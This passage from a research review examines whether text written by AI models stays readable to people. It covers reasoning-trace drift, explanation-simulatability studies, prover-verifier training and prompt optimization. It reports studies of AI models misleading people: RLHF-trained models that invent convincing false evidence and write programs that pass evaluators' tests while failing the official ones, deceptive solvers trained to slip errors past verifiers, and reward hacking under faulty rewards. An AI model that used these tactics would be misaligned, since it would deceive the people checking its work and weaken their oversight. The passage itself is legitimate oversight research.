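| Drift that nothing corrects | Falls | Hardly changes | A penalty for unusual language costs nothing |
| Imitation of human shorthand | Falls | Hardly changes | The text contains abbreviations and slips that people make |

In both tests, a model may do worse after any edit simply because the text no longer looks like its own writing. A fair comparison would include edits of the same size to ordinary passages.

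The case for a useful code rests mainly on Jose's 53 per cent figure and the slight drop in performance from DeepSeek's language reward, and both have other possible explanations. It's also hard to see what a model could gain by writing "illusions" ten times in a row. In an informal test, nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of words that it often uses in its own reasoning. It tried letter counts and ciphers, suggested that the string was nonsense, and then began repeating it uncontrollably. This is weak evidence against a code, because a model might use words in its reasoning that it can't explain. But nostalgebraist also reports that some more capable models write much plainer traces than o3, so a code like o3's can't be necessary for strong reasoning.

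Leftovers can arise from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. In a common method, the update after each trace is proportional to

*A* · Σₜ ∇ log π(token *t*),

where *A* is how much better the trace did than others on the same question, and ∇ log π(token *t*) is the change in the weights that would make token *t* more likely. The same *A* applies to every token. If a model reasons well and then happens to repeat a word, training reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition. Over many traces, useless repetition should appear in failures as often as in successes and gain nothing on average, so it needs some lucky association with good reasoning to spread. Meta observed something like this while training its coding model CWM. Gibberish usually earned less reward and declined at first, but could increase later when some traces that contained it succeeded.

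1a3orn suggests that filler might also help indirectly. A model tends to continue the pattern in its recent text, so a long run of irrelevant words could break it out of an unproductive line of thought. If so, strange text should appear in large blocks, and any other filler of the same length should work equally well. Models that can use tools should need filler less, since the results of a search or a program also interrupt the pattern.

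Uncorrected drift best explains the new meanings of "watchers" and "scoreboard". These meanings are no more compact than the ordinary ones, and they arose while the reward ignored wording. Sullivan and Koller's finding that identical models drift apart when only the random seed differs also fits this explanation, since an optimal code should vary less between runs. 1a3orn doubts that drift is the full explanation, because penalizing unusual language should then not hurt performance, and DeepSeek's penalty did. However, that penalty targeted mixed languages, so its effect is weak evidence about English words with new meanings.

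Models might also write strangely to hide their reasoning from people, but 1a3orn thinks this is unlikely unless developers penalize what the traces reveal. The word counts don't support this explanation either. A model with something to hide would have the most reason to obscure it during alignment tests, but o3 used "marinade" more often on science problems (8,344 times as often as in human text) than in those tests (6,943 times as often).

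Some traces are strange in a milder way because the model imitates human shorthand. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model whose training penalized long traces, drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning goes on. This shorthand often saves no tokens. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage in this style took 92 tokens, but would have taken only 89 with the words written out. Some of the Chinese in DeepSeek traces even contains typing errors, with one character replaced by another that sounds the same. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, but a model doesn't type, so it must have learned the habit from human text. People who write such notes themselves could probably read these traces with little help, which they couldn't do with a code that the model had invented.

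## The same explanations given to people and to models

The studies of reasoning traces used graders and weaker models to estimate what people could follow. Other researchers have tested people directly, and some also gave a model the same text and task. Most of them studied explanations of single decisions.

### Predicting a decision from its explanation

Researchers often score such an explanation by asking a reader, either a person or a model, to predict the system's output from its input, both before and after reading the explanation. The gain in accuracy is the explanation's simulatability.

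An explanation can improve readers' predictions of a system's answer just by giving the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. The system must choose whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. Its explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads this will predict "exhaustion", but won't learn why the system preferred it to passing out.

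Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if the reader can name the system's answer from the explanation alone. They work out the average gain separately for leaking explanations and for the rest, and give the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ · (average gain with leaking explanations + average gain with the others).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the reader's accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent, while the other 20 confuse the reader and lower it from 60 to 55 per cent. The overall gain is 27 points, but the adjusted score is (35 − 5)/2, or 15 points. This corrects only partly for leakage, because the leaking explanations' gain still counts in full within their own group.

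The adjustment made a large difference. On commonsense questions, a model reader predicted 92.3 per cent of the answers from one kind of machine-written explanation, and 90.1 per cent when people had supplied both the answers and the explanations. After the adjustment, the machine-written explanations scored −1.3 points and the human-written ones scored 14.7.

Another way to limit leakage is to highlight influential words in the input instead of writing prose. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) used such highlights and asked people to predict which of two words GPT-2 had chosen. Highlights that showed why GPT-2 chose one word over the other, such as "barking" over "crying", significantly improved people's predictions.

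Three members of Hase's team took the model reader's place for 600 examples to check whether it was a good substitute for a person. They saw the question, the explanation or both for each example, and nobody saw the same example in more than one form. The table gives counts of how the explanation affected each reader's predictions.

| Effect on the model | People misled | No effect on people | People helped |
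|---|---|---|---|
| Misled | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No effect | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped | 5 | 104 | 50 |

The explanation helped the model 159 times, but helped people in only 50 of those cases. It misled the model 85 times, and misled people in 23 of those cases. People and the model may respond more alike than these figures suggest. People could often predict the answer from the question alone, so the explanation added nothing. Each comparison was also between two different people's predictions, which adds noise.

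People were better at predicting people's answers, and the model was better at predicting a model's, by 12.8 points on average. Hase and colleagues call this gap a degree of pragmatic drift, a term from Lazaridou and colleagues. But they had trained the model reader on the outputs it had to predict, while the people had no practice. The gap may therefore come more from experience with the system than from the wording.

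### Predicting the answers to other questions

One way to test an explanation is to have the reader predict the model's answer to a different question, where knowing the original answer is less help. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this test counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In their example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly is not hard to find there.

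Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions for each explanation. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. An explanation's precision is the share of implied answers that the system gave. On yes-or-no questions about facts, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. These figures are modest for questions with only two possible answers, and Chen and colleagues don't report how well people would have predicted the system's answers without an explanation.

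GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-4 | A person and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about facts | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Choosing the better of two replies to a post | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues told the crowd workers to judge only what follows logically from the explanation and common knowledge, because people otherwise disagreed about how far to generalize. The agreement therefore concerns literal meaning. It doesn't show that people and models would pick up the same hints from a text.

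Asking people which explanations they find convincing cannot replace this test. Chen and colleagues had people rate each explanation's plausibility, based on its factual correctness and coherence. Across four explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01, although the raters agreed with each other reasonably well (0.39). Hase and colleagues had collected 902 ratings from crowd workers, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. A developer who trained a writer on people's approval could therefore get persuasive explanations that don't help anyone predict the system.

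Hong and Roth (2026) used counterfactual questions to compare kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations were verbalized attributions, which the researchers produced by altering parts of a passage, measuring how strongly each part influenced the model's answer, and putting the result into words. The others were rationales that the model wrote before or after answering. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

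| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The system's reasoning before it answered | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 13.8 |
| The most influential sentence and words, in a fixed template | 8.6 |
| The system's justification after it answered | 3.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 |

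The stilted sentence template did far better than the fluent rewriting, so this reader gained little from good style, though the rewriting may also have lost some of the evidence. Most of the large gain from reasoning must have come from information about the passage rather than about the system, because Llama's reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other two models' answers. The average gain for those models was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers.

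Leakage can also return in this kind of test. One follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already included the point that the passage doesn't mention such an office. Hong and Roth did not test human readers, and they leave open how closely GPT-5-mini's predictions match people's.

### Helping people to answer

An explanation can also be useful if it helps someone solve the problem, whether or not it helps them predict the system. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, read a language model's rationale, and answer again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They counted a rationale as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one.

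On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, 20 per cent of GPT-3's rationales were useful, and people answered wrongly after reading another 26 per cent. In the remaining 54 per cent of cases, people were right both before and after reading the rationale, so there was no error to correct. Excluding those cases, 44 per cent of the rationales were useful. The much smaller T5-Large was more accurate on these questions (67 per cent, against 60 for GPT-3), but only 15 per cent of its rationales were useful, and people answered wrongly after reading 44 per cent of them. Across three models, whether the model answered correctly was almost unrelated to whether its rationale helped people.

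A rationale's errors could even lead people to the correct answer. One question was whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the early twentieth century. According to the rationale, the movement began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. People who had answered "no" changed to the correct answer, "yes".

### What people understand of a reasoning trace

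In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning trace the model depends on. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple school mathematics. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence.

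Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if deleted. Participants also saw how the target would begin after the deletion. They picked the right sentence 29.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 per cent. Experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On half the questions, at least 50 per cent of the participants gave the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

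In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, had no effect on the target, even though the target seems to depend on it. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change the target.

This example also shows why the result is hard to interpret. The distance appears in the problem, so the model could find it there after the restatement was deleted, even if it would normally have used the restatement. Deleting the sentence about breaking the problem down may change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem. The test measures which deletions alter the next sentence, so a person could understand the mathematics fully and still fail it.

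Participants scored 37.8 per cent on R1's traces and 20.9 per cent on Qwen's, so the difficulty also depends on the model. Levy and colleagues did not give the questions to an independent model, which might have done just as badly. The experiment is good evidence that people can't infer from fluent text how a model will use each sentence, but it doesn't show that models read the text differently from people.

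In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared what people think of a trace with its value as training data. They collected R1's traces for questions about events that overlap in time, such as which other employer someone had while working at a certain university. GPT-4o-mini turned the traces into summaries and explanations. A fixed set of rules produced a fourth version, a short trace that named the relation between the events and quoted the relevant fact. They trained four small models on each version and recruited 100 people, 25 per version, to rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

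| Version | Helped me understand the answer | Mental demand | Accuracy of models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's original trace | 3.31 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four models |
| Summary | 4.53 | 2.87 | Usually in between |
| Explanation | 4.29 | 2.92 | Usually in between |
| Trace from rules | 4.86 | 2.31 | Lowest |

The companion paper *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people who read R1's traces found them significantly harder to follow than other readers found the rule-based traces. Length could explain much of this difference, because R1's traces are long and rambling, while the rule-based ones are only a few dozen words. The ratings also record how well people felt they understood the traces, and the study didn't test whether they actually did.

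A trace can be good training data even if it doesn't make sense. Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on rule-based traces with false contents but correct final answers. On the questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9 per cent accuracy after this training, compared with 52.9 per cent after training on true traces and 60.3 per cent after training on answers alone. With other questions or a larger model, true traces sometimes did better. A model may be learning a trace's general form, so its improvement isn't evidence that it can read something in the trace that people can't. Roytburg and colleagues came closer to testing reading, and found that R1's traces were among the most useful to weak models. People may therefore struggle with traces that help model readers, though nobody has given both readers the same traces and the same problems.

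### A shared taste for model-written text

Models and people also differ in which texts they prefer. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to recommend one of two products, but both descriptions were of the same product, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The researchers ran similar tests with scientific abstracts and, in the 2025 version, film summaries.

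Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the published data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges. The models were choosing a product, so they were in effect treating the description's style as evidence of the product's quality.

The gap was smaller for abstracts. In the 2024 version, people preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the originals about 60 per cent of the time, and most models did so 70 to 82 per cent of the time. Both people and models may have preferred GPT-4's abstracts because they were better. The human judges in that version were research assistants, and Laurito and colleagues call their results preliminary.

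Some models also tend to choose whichever text comes first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which keeps this tendency from favouring either writer, but the result then understates the model's preference. If a model ignores content and picks the first text in 80 per cent of comparisons, and picks the model-written text in 90 per cent of the rest, its measured preference is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 per cent.

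Żatuchin tested whether each model favours its own writing. The same five models served as writers and judges, so he compared how often judges chose their own text with how often they chose text by the other models. After adjusting for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general partiality, the difference was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. The judges' preference is therefore for model-written text in general.

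An independent model that reads explanations to check for drift can expose a private code, but it probably can't expose a style that all models favour, because it would favour that style too. Finding such a bias requires human readers.

### Where the readers part, and whether training widens the gap

People and models agree best on what an ordinary explanation literally implies, as the kappa values show, and their scores for neuron descriptions also tend to rise and fall together. They differ more in how much an explanation helps them and in which text they prefer. Researchers had not optimized most of these texts against the model reader, yet even the untrained captioner's text helped a retriever more than it helped people. Optimization could widen these differences.

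Two of the teams did train a writer on a model reader's score. Hase and colleagues rewarded explanations from which a model reader could predict the system's answer, and penalized leakage:

*R* = α · *p*(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) · *p*(answer | explanation),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. With one training method, the share of leaking explanations for commonsense questions fell from 85.6 to 75.2 per cent. The adjusted score improved significantly in only one of that method's four comparisons. In every version, the explanations had less wording in common with those that people write. Hase and colleagues didn't show the trained explanations to people, and they mention that this kind of training may increase pragmatic drift.

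Joshi and colleagues returned to human readers. They gave a smaller model several variations of each question, such as a rephrasing or a version with the opposite answer, and checked whether the original rationale helped it answer them. A variation scored 1 if the rationale corrected the model's answer, 0 if the model was right both with and without the rationale, and −1 if it was wrong after reading the rationale. The rationale's score was the most common value among its variations, and they trained T5-Large to produce rationales with higher scores.

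The share of rationales that were useful to people rose from 15.1 to 17.0 per cent, and the share that left people with a wrong answer fell from 44.1 to 40.2 per cent. On a test set of about 460 questions, that is roughly 9 more useful rationales and 18 fewer that left people wrong, which could be due to chance. There is no sign that training for the model reader made the text worse for people. But the optimization was weak, raising the average score only from −0.32 to −0.26, and the score's correlation with usefulness to people was just 0.22. A stronger optimizer could more easily have raised the score in ways that didn't help people.

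## Training writers for weaker checkers and for people

Other teams have used stronger optimization than Joshi and colleagues and chosen the reader more deliberately. One idea is to use a reader much weaker than the writer, in the hope that text a weak model can check will also be easier for people to check. Another is to reward the writer for text that people approve of.

### A solver, a verifier and two roles

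In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the first idea on grade-school mathematics. They first rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

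Their alternative, prover–verifier training, uses two models. The solver writes solutions. The verifier, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the solver's training compute, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. A prompt gives the solver one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write convincing correct solutions, and in the deceptive role convincing incorrect ones. Each round has two stages:

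1. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The examples come from the original solver and, after the first round, also from earlier rounds' solvers in both roles.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a fresh solver in both roles with reinforcement learning.

The reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. If *V*′ is positive, the reward is *V*′ when the solution fits the role and −*V*′ when it doesn't. If *V*′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. Suppose three solutions to one problem get scores of 1.5, 0.9 and −0.6, which average 0.6:

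| Solution | *V*′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the deceptive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Incorrect, score 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct, score −0.6 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier earns less than a wrong one that succeeds. Kirchner and colleagues prioritized convincing the verifier because training went worse when they prioritized fitting the role.

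The deceptive role gives the next verifier persuasive mistakes to learn from. Early deceptive solutions contained several obvious errors, but later ones could be almost entirely sound. One of them calculates how much paint three rooms need. Its other steps are reasonable, but it divides 1,150 square feet by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it arrives at four gallons instead of three.

### How well people could judge the solutions

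In the main human study, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgements, again with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful solver's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end they judged these solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful solver also got substantially more problems right than the original model had. The training therefore kept the text about as legible as it was at the start, whereas rewarding only correct answers had made it less legible.

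People's accuracy on the deceptive solver's solutions fell over the rounds. This result is much weaker because it comes from a ten-person pilot. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline, and practice could have hidden some of it. If the result holds, the method also produces a writer whose errors people tend to miss. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that writer to train models that find errors.

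### When a small verifier can stand in for a person

A small verifier can't fill gaps in an argument as well as the solver can, so the solver does better by writing out the steps, which should also help a person in a hurry. The two models also have little chance to develop a private code, because the verifier is frozen while the solver trains and neither model keeps its weights from one round to the next.

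The verifier can still learn conventions from the old solutions it trains on. If the helpful and deceptive solvers write in different styles, the verifier can score well by recognizing the style instead of checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues found that a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but barely better than chance in the last round. With the reward that prioritized fitting the role, the two styles stayed easy to distinguish.

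The verifier also has to be the right size. Training behaved similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's compute. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the compute made training unstable and led to repetitive nonsense, perhaps because it couldn't check the mathematics at all. When the verifier was as large as the solver, the solver's solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't get better at resisting deception. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that different training settings would have helped in both cases.

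Small models and people also have different weaknesses. A small model may lack scientific facts that an expert knows, while a person can lose patience with a long explanation. Roytburg and colleagues found that longer traces tended to be more useful to weak models (correlation 0.68), so a writer trained for those models might produce more text than a person would read.

### Reducing the loss of accuracy

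The helpful solver was less accurate than the solver trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60 and 80 per cent. This loss of accuracy is called the "legibility tax". One possible cause is that the solver has to reason and convince the verifier in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested leaving the convincing to another model.

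Kim and Lee did this with small, older models. They first trained a solver for accuracy and froze it. A translator then rewrote the solver's solutions for a verifier, and earned reward for keeping the solver's answer and for making correct solutions convincing. A deceptive translator had access to the right answer so that it could avoid it, and wrote solutions supporting wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
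|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary solver may have done badly partly because it had no separate space to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people, though they observed that the text became shorter and better organized.

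Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, which is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver reached that answer. A translator could write an excellent proof for an answer that the solver guessed. Such a proof is fine for someone who only wants to check the answer, but not for someone who wants to understand the solver. Using a translator does leave the solver's own trace alone, which is an advantage because penalizing a trace for its content can make it less informative.

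Two other methods reward a writer for helping a second model instead of convincing it. *Beyond Correctness* cuts a trace off at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of its length and rewards the writer if another model can correctly finish the problem from there. Roytburg and colleagues note that this kind of training has improved models' abilities, but its effect on legibility is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) rewards a "teacher" for explanations that make the right solution more likely for a student model. Because text could raise that probability without giving reasons the student can learn from, a second term penalizes words that are improbable under the student model given only the question and the explanation so far. This should discourage garbled text, but text that is probable under a student model may still be unclear to a person.

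### Training for human approval

A developer might try to avoid these differences by putting people's judgement into the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of doing this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings and then trains the writer to score well with that model, so the writer's actual reader is the reward model rather than a person.

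One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answers, and the other was to write programs. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one based on people's ratings of such arguments and one on their general preferences between chatbot replies. They had noticed that people checking programs usually ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as the people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

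They then had people judge outputs from before and after training, allowing three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

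Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the rise.

Training made the model better at defending wrong answers. Both versions invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its own argument, which revealed the error. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer functions, so people relied more on running tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests.

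The arguments are fluent but false, and a grader of writing quality might well have recorded an improvement. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training for approval. But nothing rewarded the quality of its arguments, so they were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure.

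Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a writer for convincing its reader, yet people's judgements improved. Their main method differs in two ways. Its reward takes account of whether the answer is right, and each new verifier learns from the tricks that worked on earlier ones. In a variant without assigned roles, they rewarded the solver only for the verifier's score, and it could exploit the early verifiers until fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were correct. Retraining made many of the verifiers harder to exploit, but the pilot found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

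Both safeguards need known correct answers. Claims about what a model was thinking have none, so developers can't apply prover–verifier training directly to those claims in an activation explanation.

### Improving text through edits in English

Another way to keep text readable is to change the search method that produces it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimized written instructions for a model reader, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A second model, such as GPT-5.2, received the current instructions, Qwen's attempts and their rewards, then wrote a revision. If the revision led to higher rewards on the same batch of tasks, it joined a pool of candidates for further editing.

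The three tasks had deliberately faulty rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and following the hint earned the reward. The instructions that made Qwen exploit such faults usually described the trick in plain English. The trick appeared less consistently in the reasoning traces of models trained to do the same by reinforcement learning. This comparison relies on labels from model judges, which matched those of two human annotators 88 per cent of the time. The annotators matched each other 93 per cent of the time.

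The comparison favours the instructions, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks simple enough for a model to carry out without writing any reasoning. In most runs they also asked the editing model to look for such tricks, but the instructions did better than the traces even without this request.

The text probably stayed readable because a model that writes ordinary English proposed every change. Melamed and colleagues' token-by-token search didn't use such a model. The editing model has to understand the current text to improve it, and its proposals are sentences. Its weights also stay fixed, so reward can't make it more likely to produce strange wording. Reward can do this to a writer that is being trained, and a KL penalty and a warm start only slow the change.

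In two of the three tasks, none of the method's instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Readable instructions can also cause a behaviour without openly describing it. One prompt described Qwen as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another told it to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and it began to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Most such cases appeared after another model had deleted the explicit description of the trick but left phrases like these. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice them, but they didn't test this. Shortening the instructions may help, because they could often cut more than half the text while keeping at least 95 per cent of the reward.

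The same approach can improve reasoning traces. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded traces that let another model predict the writer's answer to a changed question. For example, the original question might mention that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and that model has to predict what the writer would answer without the remark. If a trace failed, the writer rewrote it to state the remark's influence, then trained on the new version. This was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

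The reader's score for detecting such influence rose by 35 points, but its accuracy on more general changes to the question rose by only 2. The improvement also didn't extend to remarks that argued against an answer. The writer may have learned to report a particular kind of influence more than to explain its reasoning in general.

### Choosing the reader

A designer who wants text that people can use has four main options, which can be combined.

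| Choice | What it helps prevent or detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker reader | Missing steps | False claims that the reader can't check |
| Several readers | Codes that work with only one reader | Habits that all the readers share |
| A fixed reader | New codes that writer and reader develop together | Weaknesses the reader already has |
| Periodic tests on people | Loss of human understanding | Changes that don't affect the task tested |

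Training writers with a weaker checker has the most direct support from human tests, but mainly for short math problems with known answers. Its advantage also depends on retraining the checker against deceptive text.

The case for using several readers is less direct. Roytburg and colleagues found that their two weak models ranked the usefulness of other models' traces very similarly (rank correlation 0.90), and a third, somewhat stronger model mostly agreed. So a second reader would have added little for those traces, but the models that wrote them hadn't been trained for any of these readers. After such training, an independent reader can expose a code, as it did in Dingeto's stories. Training with several readers would reduce the reward for using such a code. However, even readers from different model families may share a preference for model-written text.

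A fixed reader can't learn new meanings, but a writer could learn to exploit weaknesses in both the frozen negotiating partner and the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study. One alternative is a fixed checking procedure written by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier work in which such a procedure questions a model about each answer and has to reject wrong answers from any writer. This avoids a learned reader's quirks, but it requires someone who can specify what counts as a valid answer.

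Tests on people are slow, but they don't have to be frequent. At up to 45 seconds each, 2,000 judgements take at most 25 hours. If half use text from before training and half use text from after it, and the judgements are independent, the test would detect a fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent about three times in four. It should include false explanations and measure how often people recognize them, because the training by Wen and colleagues would have looked like a success if they had asked only whether people approved of the outputs.
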